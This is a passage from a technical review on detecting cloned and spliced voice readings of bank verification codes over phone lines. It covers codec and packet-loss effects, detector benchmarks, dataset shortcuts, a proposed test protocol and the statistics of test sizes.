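| Narrowband coding | Everything above 4 kHz | Few |
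| Speech codec | Small irregularities that are unusual in speech | Coding noise that resembles a vocoder's |
| Packet loss and concealment | Whatever the lost packets contained | Short gaps, repeats and invented sound |
| Added high frequencies | Few | Sound that software generated |

The entries about spliced digits are inferences, because the experiments used clones.

Noise suppression probably matters most for a splice, because it reduces the changes in background noise between digits from different calls. It can also leave a fan audible under "seven" but not in the pause that follows. Many mobile phones also stop sending sound during pauses, and the receiving equipment fills the silence with artificial noise. So even when Anna's code is genuine, the background the bank hears can change at the edges of each digit, which is where a splice has its joins.

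*AUDDT* (2025), which describes a toolkit for testing detectors on 31 datasets, warns that a sensitive detector may mistake the traces of noise suppression for manipulation and reject real speech. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) tested a related effect using dynamic-range compression, which makes loud sounds quieter and quiet ones louder. With thresholds fixed in advance, false rejections rose to between 8.38% and 11.93%, while false acceptances changed little. The detectors had learned to associate flattened loudness and codec noise with synthesis. A bank that set its threshold on uncompressed speech could reject about one in ten honest callers whose phones process sound this way.

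In *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025), cleaning up noisy and MP3-compressed recordings with a commercial speech enhancer improved deepfake detection. However, an enhancer would also remove differences in background noise between spliced digits. A bank that used one would do better to run its clone detector on the enhanced copy and any splice detector on the original.

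### Lost packets and false joins

Digital calls carry speech in packets, often of 20 milliseconds each. The packets travel separately and can arrive out of order, too late or not at all, as *A Time-Frequency Generative Adversarial based method for Audio Packet Loss Concealment* (2023) explains. The receiving software fills each gap with an estimate of the missing sound, called packet loss concealment, so that the listener does not notice.

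Each filled gap starts and ends with a join between real and invented sound, so it can look to a detector like a very short insert in a partial fake. A three-second code spans 150 packets. If the network loses 1% of packets independently, 78% of genuine codes lose at least one (1 − 0.99^150). At 5%, the average code loses 7.5 packets, more than the five joins in a spliced six-digit code. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so they affect fewer calls but leave longer gaps.

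The position of a break helps somewhat in telling splices from packet losses, since joins between whole digits fall at the digits' edges and packet losses can fall anywhere. A bank that receives the call as internet packets could also note which ones were missing and disregard breaks at those points, but its records would not show packets lost earlier in the route, such as between Anna's phone and the mobile mast. *SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes using packet timing in detection but leaves it to future work.

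Codecs and concealment can hide a clone as well. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection*, explain that AMR-WB, a codec for mobile calls, represents sound through a model of ordinary speech and may discard sounds that fit the model poorly. Concealment then fills the gaps with typical speech patterns, smoothing away more traces of cloning. Of the six codecs they compared, Opus, which many internet calling apps use, disturbed the acoustic features least, and EVS, a standard codec for 4G and 5G calls, disturbed them most. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because it is based on plots of the features.

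The same smoothing should affect the join between two recordings. Speech codecs represent sounds like a click at the join poorly. An abrupt change of pitch or an odd rhythm should survive better, because a codec has to preserve pitch and rhythm for speech to sound natural.

### Telephone results in ASVspoof

The 2021 challenge gave an early measure of how telephone networks affect detection. AASIST had an EER below 1% on the 2019 recordings, but *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) reports 8.15% for it on the 2021 telephone recordings. *RawTFNet* (Xiao, Dang and Das, 2025) lists 10.51% for AASIST and 9.50% for RawNet2 on the same set.

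Self-supervised front ends have since removed most of that loss. Fake-Mamba, a detector by Xuan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), had an EER of 0.97% on the 2021 telephone recordings. Xuan and colleagues trained it on recordings from the 2019 challenge, which had no telephone audio, but they added artificial distortion to those recordings.

Some low error rates on the 2021 data may depend on silence. The organisers held back part of the evaluation data, with the silences trimmed. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri, 2025), the best all-round detector had an EER of 2.12% on the main evaluation set and 7.82% on the trimmed part. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) removes silence from all recordings before scoring them, and its detector had nearly the same EER on both, 6.4% and 6.5%. A spoken code contains several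 pauses, and a fraudster who splices one together can choose how long the pauses are.

Comparing codecs in ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues found that recordings processed with the neural codec Encodec, alone or combined with MP3, were the hardest to classify. Conventional codecs at 8 kHz came next, followed by those at 16 kHz. Detectors received a weighted error score that counts a false rejection almost twice as heavily as a false acceptance, and one that accepted everything would score 1. On Encodec recordings, the best closed-condition entry scored 0.35 and the next best 0.55.

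The losses were much smaller in the open condition, where teams could use self-supervised front ends. The top three entries scored below 0.2 on Encodec recordings. The median for the better half of entries was 0.26 on Encodec and below 0.2 for every other codec group. The 8 kHz results matter more to a bank because Encodec is not a telephone codec.

### Why narrowband speech is harder

Detection is harder partly because the audio loses everything above 4 kHz. *Multi-Task Transformer for Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection via Formant Modeling* (2026) describes a detector trained without distorted audio. Its AUC on ASVspoof 5 was already lower for recordings processed with codecs, and it fell by a further 16.8% for 8 kHz Opus, 12.0% for AMR and 14.7% for Speex.

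Telephone coding also weakens evidence at frequencies that it keeps. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) examines the first formant, the lowest resonance of the speaker's vocal tract, which lies well within the telephone band. G.711, the standard landline codec, shifted measures of this resonance by 13–51% of the original gap between genuine and fake speech. MP3 and AAC shifted most measures by 1–10% of that gap.

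Lopez and colleagues cite earlier work showing that detectors with self-supervised front ends rely mainly on frequencies between 0.1 and 2.4 kHz. A narrowband call carries most of that range, which may explain why the open entries in ASVspoof 5 lost less accuracy.

One of their detectors had an EER of 19.26% on a sample of the ASVspoof 5 test recordings. It recognised the attacks almost perfectly, but made errors mainly on genuine speech that codecs had altered. At a bank, such errors would cause honest callers to be turned away.

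Lopez and colleagues then trained detectors on ASVspoof 5 data. Adding Encodec to the training audio lowered the EER only from 7.68% to 7.58%. Adding noise, room echo and RawBoost, a standard set of artificial distortions, lowered it to 3.57%. Training on varied distortions therefore seems to help more than adding the hardest codec.

This kind of training may make splices harder to detect. RawBoost can add bursts of impulsive noise, which resemble clicks. A detector trained on genuine speech containing this noise should learn to ignore clicks, including those at joins. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would fit with Su and colleagues' finding that training on splices removed most of a detector's reaction to them.

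### Detecting a clone in two seconds or less

*Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of short clips. The researchers wanted to recognise a cloned voice from a single word such as "Hi", and tested clips of 0.5 to 2 seconds. The table gives average EERs over six conditions for two older detectors and for S-MGAA, the best of their own systems.

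| Detector | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 21.38% | 4.43% | 2.43% | 1.70% |
| AASIST | 5.88% | 4.73% | 2.10% | 0.99% |
| S-MGAA | 3.44% | 1.50% | 0.75% | 0.36% |

S-MGAA works on cepstral coefficients. A short clip holds little information about how speech changes over time, so the system compensates by analysing the frequencies at several scales.

The six conditions come from *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, an earlier paper by the same group (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The first has 4,000 clean recordings, half of them fake. For each of the other five, the researchers passed every recording through six codecs and then simulated packet loss of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%.

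Clip length affected S-MGAA's accuracy more than packet loss did. With two-second clips, its EER rose from 0.25% with no packet loss to 0.78% with 20% packet loss. With half-second clips, its EER was 3.00% even with no packet loss.

These error rates are low partly because the test resembled the training. The detectors were trained on about 1.8 million recordings with the same codecs and loss rates, made from six public collections that cover 36 ways of generating speech. The test used different recordings from the same collections. Training on degraded speech clearly helped. In the 2025 paper, three older detectors trained on clean speech had EERs that averaged 5.3 percentage points higher for coded speech than for clean speech, and retraining removed the difference. With half-second clips, however, the retrained AASIST did worse on clean speech (8.15%) than on coded speech (4.78%), presumably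 because its new training data contained no clean recordings.

The test also omitted narrowband calls, spoken codes and splices, all of which matter to a bank. All six codecs ran at 16 kHz, which is wideband, and the speech was either entirely genuine or entirely fake. The 0.36% EER measures how well a detector can recognise a familiar kind of clone in two seconds of wideband speech.

Other studies found much higher error rates for short recordings.

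| Detector | Training data | Test data | EER on short recordings | EER on longer recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawTFNet | ASVspoof 2019, in 4-second pieces | An ASVspoof evaluation set | Above 10% under 2 s | About 5% at 2–4 s |
| Fake-Mamba, main version | ASVspoof 2019, in 4.2-second pieces | In-the-Wild | 9.75% under 3 s | 2.71% above 6 s |
| Fake-Mamba, ConBiMamba version | ASVspoof 2019, in 4.2-second pieces | In-the-Wild | 9.44% under 3 s | 3.88% above 6 s |

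Xiao and colleagues do not say which ASVspoof edition they used for the comparison by length. In-the-Wild contains online recordings of politicians and celebrities, and fakes of them.

Several differences between the studies help explain the gap. RawTFNet and Fake-Mamba were trained on clips of about four seconds and then tested on shorter recordings, while Shi and colleagues matched the length of their training clips to the test. RawTFNet and Fake-Mamba were also trained on only six kinds of attack, and Fake-Mamba was tested on voices, microphones and generators from an unrelated collection. The three detectors were never tested on the same recordings, so the results do not show which would do best on a two-second code.

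A bank's situation is closer to the one in Fake-Mamba, because the bank does not know which generator a fraudster will use. But a detector with broader and more recent training may do better than an error rate near 10%. The results consistently show that detectors make more mistakes with only a second or two of speech, which fits the weaker results Negroni and colleagues got with half-second pieces.

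### How much speech a code supplies

None of these studies measured how long people take to read a code, so the following example assumes that each digit takes 0.4 seconds to say. It also assumes that a quick reader pauses for 0.12 seconds between digits and a slow reader for 0.4 seconds.

| | Four-digit code | Six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| Total time, quick reader | 2.0 s | 3.0 s |
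| Total time, slow reader | 2.8 s | 4.4 s |

A slow reader takes longer to read a code but gives the bank no more speech. So a vendor's claim that its product needs "three seconds of audio" is ambiguous, because a six-digit code may provide three seconds of audio but only 2.4 seconds of speech.

Many detectors also expect a fixed input of about four seconds. Some developers repeat a shorter recording until it is long enough, as Xiao and colleagues did in training. If a bank did this to its calls, it would add a join to every genuine code that was too short. Software that looks for splices should analyze the recording before anyone repeats or pads it.

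A longer code also gives a detector more joins to find. If a detector had an independent 50% chance of catching each join, it would detect 88% of spliced four-digit codes, which have three joins, and 97% of six-digit codes, which have five.

The bank could get more speech by scoring the surrounding conversation. Anna might supply another ten seconds by giving her name and explaining why she is calling. That should make a clone easier to detect if the fraudster uses it for the whole call and the detector can handle longer, messier audio. *LENS-DF* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on noisy recordings of 15 to 50 seconds with several speakers. A detector trained on short, clean speech had an EER of 0.15% on similar speech and 2.9% on the long recordings. After training on four-second pieces of noisy, multi-speaker audio, the best detector reached 0.6%.

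In those long recordings, seven of every ten segments in a fake were synthetic. A fraudster could instead talk to the bank in his own voice and use a clone only for the code. The clone would then supply 2.4 of 12.4 seconds, or 19% of the speech. ARCAS caught only about 27% of partial fakes in that range. A single score for the whole call could therefore miss the fake, so the bank should also score the code separately.

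Conversation would still help expose the fraud, because a fraudster cannot answer an unexpected question with recorded digits. He would have to use his own voice, which speaker verification may reject, or a cloned voice, which an anti-spoofing detector may catch. On a fully automated line, though, the caller may say little besides the code.

### Tests on real calls

Delgado and colleagues at Microsoft ran the test closest to a bank's situation. Eighty people around the world played honest customers and fraudsters in phone calls to call-centre agents. They used various phones and loudspeakers and chose their own speech generators. The researchers collected 2,263 segments from these calls, 1,120 of which contained fakes, and used none of the segments for training.

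Delgado and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of genuine speech. Their preferred system, which uses a WavLM front end, then caught 88.2% of the clones fed directly into a call and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. A bank using that threshold would turn away 1 of every 100 honest callers and let through about 12 of every 100 clones fed directly into a call. The paper uses "false alarm" to mean genuine speech flagged as fake, which is the reverse of its meaning in ASVspoof papers.

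These detection rates are averages over six decision points, after 2, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 seconds of speech with the pauses removed. A six-digit code would supply enough speech only for the 2-second point. Detection usually improves with more speech, so the rate for a code on its own is probably lower than the average.

Detection improved considerably when the researchers sent thousands of generated recordings through real phone calls, either directly or from a loudspeaker, and added the results to the training data. On the role-played calls, this generally helped more than adding a much larger set of recordings processed with vocoders and neural codecs. With all the extra data, a detector with 3.55 million parameters caught 89.4% of injected clones, slightly more than the WavLM system with nearly 318 million. The larger system was much better at detecting clones played through a loudspeaker.

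The calls contained no splices, and Delgado and colleagues' software could make splices harder to find because it removes pauses before the detector receives the audio. A genuine six-digit code spoken with clear pauses would reach the detector as digits pushed together, with five artificial joins between them. The detector has to treat these joins as normal, and a fraudster's joins would look much the same.

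Xue and colleagues tested internet calls on a larger scale, sending genuine and generated speech between two computers through seven platforms, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. The finished collection has about 600 hours of speech. A detector trained on the original files had an EER of 5.42% on similar files and 13.79% after transmission, ranging from 6.79% to 20.40% depending on the platform. The same type of detector trained only on ASVspoof 5 had an EER above 40% even before transmission, so unfamiliar speech was a greater problem for it than the platforms were.

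Training on transmitted speech lowered the average EER for transmitted recordings to 8.35%. The researchers reduced it further, to 6.77%, by training on each recording before and after transmission. They averaged the detector's features over each phoneme and minimised

L = ½ (L_a + L_b) + λ × MSE(p_a, p_b)

where L_a and L_b are the classification losses for the two versions, p_a and p_b are the phoneme averages, MSE is the mean squared difference between them and λ sets its weight. The last term pushes the detector towards features that a call does not change. This works well for clones, whose traces run through the whole utterance, but the averaging could blur a join.

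Banerjee and colleagues designed their detector for equipment inside a phone network. It had an EER of 5.05% on speech passed through a simulated 8 kHz telephone channel and 1.25% on wideband speech. The two results come from different collections, so the channel may not account for the whole difference. The test included no live calls, and every type of attack in it also appeared in training.

### Delay

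A detector also has to produce a result while the caller is still on the line. *CallShield* (2026), which describes authenticating callers with inaudible watermarks, sets a limit of 200 milliseconds because longer delays disturb a conversation. That limit applies to anything that delays the sound. A detector can avoid delaying it by analysing a copy of the audio, and a caller who has just read out a code expects a short wait anyway.

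Commercial detectors appear fast enough. The company Neural Defend published these processing times in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). All except the last are vendors' own figures.

| Detector | Processing time per file |
|---|---|
| ARCAS 90M (Neural Defend) | 89 ms |
| ARCAS 290M (Neural Defend) | 118 ms |
| Pindrop | 282 ms |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 399 ms |
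| Whispeak | 1,052 ms |
| Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | 1,164 ms |

The speeds given for the two ARCAS models imply that the files were about three seconds long, roughly the time it takes to say a six-digit code. Even the slowest detector would finish within 1.2 seconds of receiving the code, though a bank's equipment and network could add delay.

Some published delays cover only part of the process. Banerjee and colleagues' hardware returns a decision 220 nanoseconds after the acoustic measurements are ready, which leaves out the time to collect and measure the speech. Shi and colleagues report that S-MGAA processes two-second clips in a tenth of their duration, or about 0.2 seconds, on a desktop computer with a graphics card. Collecting more speech takes much longer than analysing it. A second six-digit code would add at least three seconds to the call, plus the time to read the new prompt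 to the caller.

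## Testing whether a detector works on spliced codes

A bank can find out whether a detector catches spliced codes only by testing it on spliced codes. Error rates from other recordings are a poor substitute, because a rate measured on one collection of fakes often doesn't hold even for another collection of the same kind.

### How scores change between collections

Four ASVspoof 5 teams reran their detectors on other collections after the challenge and got much higher error rates. Wang and colleagues report these equal error rates (EERs) and identify the teams by code.

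| Team | ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 2015 | ASVspoof 2019, generated speech | ASVspoof 2021, telephone | ASVspoof 2021, compressed audio | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T36 | 3.37% | 10.8% | 16.27% | 15.73% | 11.57% | 14.71% |
| T27 | 3.30% | 10.4% | 17.33% | 18.7% | 10.63% | 13.37% |
| T23 | 4.23% | 12.3% | 16.73% | 13.13% | 14.87% | 10.2% |
| T43 | 4.33% | 10.6% | 26.63% | 25.57% | 14.2% | 6.85% |

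Outside ASVspoof 5, only T43's result on In-the-Wild was below 10%. A likely cause of the increase is that the detectors had adapted to home recordings of audiobooks, whereas the older ASVspoof collections mostly use studio speech. Better fakes can't explain it, since the 2015 attacks are much older than most of those in ASVspoof 5.

The ASVspoof 5 scores would also have been little help in choosing between the four detectors. The scores differ by about one percentage point, but the detectors' EERs on telephone recordings ranged from 13% to 26%. T43 did best on In-the-Wild and worst on the 2019 and 2021 telephone sets.

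More training data doesn't reliably fix this. Wang and colleagues trained a wav2vec 2.0 detector on different combinations of three ASVspoof training sets and tested each version on 14 collections. The table shows some of the EERs.

| Test recordings | Trained on ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 5 and 2015 | ASVspoof 5, 2015 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 2.50% | 2.01% | 3.06% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 8.13% | 8.83% | 3.89% |
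| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 10.21% | 10.55% | 7.28% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 10.55% | 12.18% | 11.67% |
| CodecFake | 21.68% | 25.88% | 25.09% |
| Sonar | 25.59% | 15.48% | 25.64% |
| All 14 collections pooled | 15.20% | 12.65% | 14.09% |

Adding the 2015 data gave the best pooled result, yet it raised the error rate on nine of the 14 collections. Large gains on a few collections, such as Sonar, outweighed many small losses. Adding the 2019 data as well improved results on telephone recordings but undid the gain on Sonar.

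Lopez and colleagues also got worse results on ASVspoof 5 after adding training data from other sources. Their detector's EER on ASVspoof 5 was 4.98% when they trained it on that collection alone, and 10.17% when they added ASVspoof 2019 and their own vocoder-made fakes. They got their best average by leaving the ASVspoof 5 recordings out of the training data and training the detector to imitate a second one trained only on ASVspoof 5. This lowered the EER on ASVspoof 5 to 4.48%.

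Retraining a detector on more data may therefore make it better or worse at catching spliced codes, and the vendor's published error rates won't show which.

### Shortcuts in the recordings

Accidental differences between genuine and faked recordings, such as their length, give a detector a shortcut.

Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues (2024), in *ASASVIcomtech*, examined the ASVspoof 5 training data before entering the challenge. The genuine recordings were spread fairly evenly between 10 and 20 seconds, while the fakes clustered around 11 seconds. A network could learn that anything longer than 15 seconds is probably genuine, which would correctly identify about half of the genuine recordings without analyzing the voice. It could also use silence before the speech, which occurred only in genuine recordings and in fakes from two of the eight generators.

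The ASVspoof 5 organisers tried to reduce such differences only in the development and evaluation recordings. In their paper on the collection, Wang and colleagues explain that they deliberately left the training set unchanged to encourage teams to find methods that avoid shortcuts. A bank that trains its own detector on ASVspoof 5 therefore has to deal with these differences itself.

Martín-Doñas and colleagues trimmed the silences when training their open-condition detectors. The EER of their combined system still rose from 0.65% in the challenge's progress phase to 5.02% in the final evaluation, so removing a known shortcut such as silence does not make early results reliable.

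Silence has a large effect in the 2019 data, where genuine recordings have longer silences at both ends than fakes do. To measure this effect, Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained small classifiers on each of the 12 layers of a fixed WavLM network. They trained each classifier with and without the silences, then tested it both ways. For classifiers trained with silence, trimming it from the test recordings raised the EER by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer.

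The size of the effect also depended on the attack, and was greatest for A10, a text-to-speech system that combines Tacotron 2 and WaveRNN. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes a control detector that receives only the lengths of the silences. This detector gave strong evidence of fakery for speech made with the same two programs.

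A bank testing a detector on spoken codes could run into the same problem. If testers leave short, regular gaps between spliced digits while live callers pause naturally, a detector could do well on the test by measuring pauses. A fraudster who left more natural gaps would then get past the detector.

### Telling a shortcut from a bad phone line

A detector can also fail because a phone line has removed the evidence it needs. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) separates this cause from reliance on a shortcut by changing one property of the test recordings at a time and comparing several detectors. A poor channel tends to affect all the detectors about equally, whereas removing a shortcut mainly hurts those that relied on it.

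One experiment added four seconds of digital silence to the start of each fake in ASVspoof 2019. It kept each detector's threshold fixed and measured the effect with a weighted error score.

| Training | Cost before | Approximate cost after |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 with RawBoost distortions | 0.004 | 0.26 |
| ASVspoof 2019 with a wider set of distortions, including trimmed silences | 0.203 | 0.30 |
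| ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5 with RawBoost distortions | 0.006 | 0.10 |

The first detector's detection cost rose to about 65 times its original value, while the second's rose by only about half. By contrast, the GSM mobile-phone codec raised their detection costs by similar proportions, 81% and 68%. Adding ASVspoof 5 to the training data reduced the dependence on silence but did not remove it.

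The ratios alone can be misleading. Adding silence barely changed the second detector's results, but it still performed worse than the first detector on the altered recordings. It no longer used the shortcut, but it had not learned an equally good replacement. A bank should look at the error rates on the altered recordings as well as how much those rates changed.

The experiment was also severe, because the detectors take in only about four seconds of audio and four seconds of silence at the start could push most of the speech out of the input. The result for silence added at the end is more convincing, because the start of the recording is unchanged. Adding silence there still raised the first detector's detection cost to about 45 times the original.

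### A test for spoken codes

The following test is a proposal. Nobody appears to have run it.

Volunteers would read codes on several days, over the phones they normally use. The tester would then prepare eight kinds of recording.

| Recording | What it contains | Should the bank accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Live code | A volunteer reads the code during a call | Yes |
| Disturbed live code | A live code with long pauses, a corrected digit or lost packets | Yes |
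| Whole replay | An unedited earlier recording of the volunteer reading the same code | No |
| Rejoined code | The whole replay, cut between digits and rejoined in the original order | No |
| Splice from one session | Digits from one day's recordings in a new order | No |
| Splice across sessions | Digits from several days' recordings | No |
| Cloned code | A clone of the volunteer's voice reading the code | No |
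| Mixture | Recorded digits with one or two cloned digits | No |

Each volunteer should supply all eight kinds with the same final code, so that the words and voice are the same in each. If some volunteers appeared only as genuine callers and others only in fakes, a detector could score well by recognising the speakers.

The test includes disturbed live codes because honest callers hesitate and packet loss can create something like a join. A corrected digit, such as "four, zero, one, sorry, seven", may make the speech recogniser prompt for the code again. The tester should still record the countermeasure's decision, because a caller who stumbles shouldn't also be treated as a fraud.

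Testers need to check cloned codes before using them. Gómez and Gibson, in *Dataset Card for WordSpoof*, checked their 70,179 computer-generated single words for empty, overlong or extra speech and found defects in 3.9% of them, and in 13% of those from one generator. Their check doesn't detect a clone that fluently says the wrong word, so testers would also need to confirm the digits. A clone that reads the wrong code would fail at the speech recogniser, and counting that failure as a success for the countermeasure would make the product look better than it is.

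The recorded codes should be played into calls both directly and through a loudspeaker, over the same phones, networks and codecs as the live codes. Software simulation is easier but may not match real calls closely enough. In *PhoneSpoof*, Lavrentyeva, Novoselov and colleagues trained a detector on recordings sent through a short telephone cable. Its equal error rate (EER) was 7.79% on similar recordings and 26.85% on recordings from real phone lines. Training on the real lines and testing on the cable gave an EER of 49.90%, no better than guessing.

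Those results also show why every kind of recording should share the same source and route. In the tests on real lines, the genuine speech came from a collection of telephone speech, while the fakes were ASVspoof recordings that the researchers sent through their own equipment. The detector could have learned to tell the two sources apart, which would help explain why it failed so completely on the cable recordings.

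Many detectors need a fixed length of audio, so a tester might pad short codes with zeros. Elabid and Arar found that this padding changes WavLM's features even in the part of the recording that contains speech, because the network's first layer adjusts its values using the whole input. If testers padded splices more than live codes, they would create a new shortcut.

### Keeping training and test material apart

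If a vendor or bank trains a detector on spliced codes, no speaker, recording session or speech generator should appear in both the training and test data. Each of these overlaps can inflate the test results in a different way.

If the training and test sets share speakers, a detector may associate certain voices with fake audio. If they share recording sessions, it may rely on the background hum of a particular room. If they share generators, it may rely on traces of a familiar vocoder, and the test results would not show how it handles a new one.

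The same applies to the software that joins the digits. *Analyzing the Impact of Splicing Artifacts in Partially Fake Speech Signals* (2024) describes a simple method that separates spliced from unspliced recordings in collections of partial fakes using only the traces left by joining. A detector could learn one program's traces just as easily, so the test should include joining methods that are absent from the training material.

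A detector can also be less accurate in a language it wasn't trained on. Lavrentyeva and colleagues' detector, trained on English, had an EER of 0.03% on English recordings but 5.52% on Russian ones. Adding Russian to the training data lowered the Russian EER to 0.51%. A bank whose customers read codes in two languages should report results for each.

### Interpreting the results

The test is useful mainly because pairs of recordings differ in one main respect.

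| Comparison | Main difference |
|---|---|
| Live code and whole replay fed directly into the call | The route into the call |
| Whole replay fed in directly and through a loudspeaker | The loudspeaker and the room |
| Whole replay and rejoined code | The joins |
| Rejoined code and splice from one session | The order, rhythm and melody of the digits |
| Splice from one session and splice across sessions | Background noise, microphone and the voice on different days |
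| Splice and the same splice with one digit cloned | Synthetic speech |
| Live code and disturbed live code | Pauses, corrections or lost packets |

The last row should be split by type of disturbance when there are enough recordings.

Comparing the splices only with live codes would be misleading, because the splices come from stored files and a detector could flag them for how they entered the call. If it flags whole replays just as often, it is probably not detecting the joins. The bank is still right to reject a whole replay, but that doesn't show that the detector can catch a splice sent by another route.

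Suppose a detector produced the following results with one fixed threshold. The numbers are invented.

| Recording, fed in directly where applicable | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|
| Live code | 1% |
| Disturbed live code | 2% |
| Whole replay | 1% |
| Rejoined code | 3% |
| Splice from one session | 5% |
| Splice across sessions | 70% |
| Cloned code | 95% |

This detector catches clones well but rarely detects joins. It catches splices across sessions mainly because the background or the voice changes between digits. A fraudster who spliced digits from one long phone call would get through about 95% of the time. If the bank combined the results for both kinds of splice, it would get a detection rate of about 38% and might wrongly assume that this rate applied to each kind.

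If the detector also flagged 40% of the disturbed live codes, the 70% would be much less impressive. The detector might be reacting to any irregularity between digits, and the bank would turn away callers who hesitate or have a bad connection.

Before testing any product, the bank should check how well a few crude measurements separate genuine recordings from fake ones. Total length, the silence at each end, the average pause and the loudness would be enough to start with. If any of these predicts which codes are fake, the recordings need fixing. Gómez and Gibson ran this kind of check on WordSpoof. A simple classifier that didn't use the words themselves ranked a fake above a genuine recording 94% of the time for single words and 98% for "yes" and "no". A detector with a similar score on those recordings might not be detecting voice cloning at all.

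The tester can then trim the silence from the ends of every recording and score the detector again, as Elabid and Arar did. The tester could also even out the pauses between digits, but this means editing the live codes too, so the edited live codes should not count towards the false rejection rate. A large drop in detection after either change suggests that the detector relied on a shortcut, particularly if other detectors show no such drop.

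### How many recordings are enough

Suppose the detector catches all 300 spliced codes in a test. Its true false acceptance rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 catches in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

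If the detector catches all 300 splices in a test, the bank can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of such splices. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a miss. A single miss in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The same arithmetic applies to false rejections. If 300 people each read one live code and the detector accepts them all, the bank can be fairly confident that the detector rejects no more than about 1% of similar callers. For a bank with a million calls a month, 1% is still 10,000 calls, so the bank may need to test more live codes than fakes.

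These calculations assume independent trials, and 300 recordings from ten people do not meet that assumption. If a detector catches one splice of Anna's voice, it will probably catch the next one too, because the voice, phone and room are the same. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between results for the same person. The table applies it to 300 trials, 30 from each of ten people, with no misses.

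| Correlation within a person | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.3 | 31 | 9.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

If the detector misses nothing, the tester can't estimate the correlation from the data and has to either assume a value or, preferably, test more people. If the detector fails on 5% of voices, a test with ten people has a 60% chance of including none of those voices (0.95^10). With 60 people, the chance falls to about 5%. One splice from each of 300 people would be far more informative than 30 from each of ten.

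Elabid and Arar deal with repeated recordings by resampling whole speakers many times and recalculating the error rate for each resample, which shows how much the result depends on who took part. This works well when there are some errors to resample, but if there are none, every resample has an error rate of zero and the method wrongly shows no uncertainty. The tester should then use the formula above, with the number of people as a cautious count of trials.

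Clones can be repetitive too. WordSpoof includes three versions of each word from a generator called Kokoro, which has no setting for varying how it reads a word. Gómez and Gibson therefore treat the 1,863 Kokoro recordings as about 621 independent ones. They also warn that near-copies ended up in both the training and test sets.

Even with 300 different speakers, the limit would apply only to the kind of attack tested. If one technician made every splice with one program, we could infer little from the 1% limit about splices made with another program.

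### Available recordings

No public dataset appears to contain spliced or cloned digit strings sent over telephone lines, but several collections have some of the necessary parts.

| Collection | Useful contents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| WordSpoof | 138,555 genuine and 70,179 synthetic recordings of single words | Digit strings, splices, phone lines |
| PhoneSpoof | Synthetic speech and replays sent over real phone lines | Spoken codes, splices |
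| University of New Brunswick recordings | Genuine and replayed pass-phrases, recorded at both ends of a phone connection | Random codes, splices, clones |
| Telephone digit collection listed by ISLRN | 9,750 digit strings from 649 people at 8 kHz | Fakes of any kind |
| RSR2015 | Random digit strings from 300 people, in nine sessions each | Fakes, phone lines |

The New Brunswick collection, *Audio recordings of genuine and replayed speech* (2020), is a useful model for a new collection. Its creators recorded each phrase simultaneously near the speaker and at the far end of the call, so a researcher can see what the phone connection changed. The digit collection in the language-resource registry ISLRN has the right kind of speech and the right channel, but each person read only about 15 items, and the listing doesn't mention repeat sessions.

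RSR2015 is the most promising source of digits for splices. A*STAR, the Singapore research agency that created it, says in *RSR2015 Overview & Specifications* that each volunteer made 657 recordings on mobile phones and tablets, including digits and short pass-phrases. Each person recorded in nine sessions, so a tester could compare splices made within one session with splices that combine sessions, then send both through real phone calls.

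RSR2015 has 300 speakers, so a test that needs one splice from each of 300 people would leave none for training. It also has no live calls, so a bank could use it to study how detectors respond to joins, but would have to record its own customers or volunteers to find out how many honest callers the same detector would reject.

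## Combining scores and setting the alarm threshold

After choosing and testing a detector, a bank has to turn the detector's score into a decision about a caller. The right threshold depends on how rare fakes are, how serious each kind of error is, and what the bank does after an alarm. If 20 calls in 100,000 are fake, a detector with a 3% error rate flags about 150 genuine callers for every fake it catches.

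### Three decisions on one call

When Anna reads "four, zero, seven, one, seven, three", the bank has to decide whether the digits are right, whether the voice is hers and whether the speech is genuine. In the simplest design, a separate program with its own threshold makes each decision, and the bank accepts the call only if it passes all three.

Each check adds some false rejections. If the speech recogniser wrongly rejects 1% of genuine callers, speaker verification rejects 2% and the countermeasure rejects 1%, and the errors are independent, the bank turns away about 4% of genuine callers (1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99).

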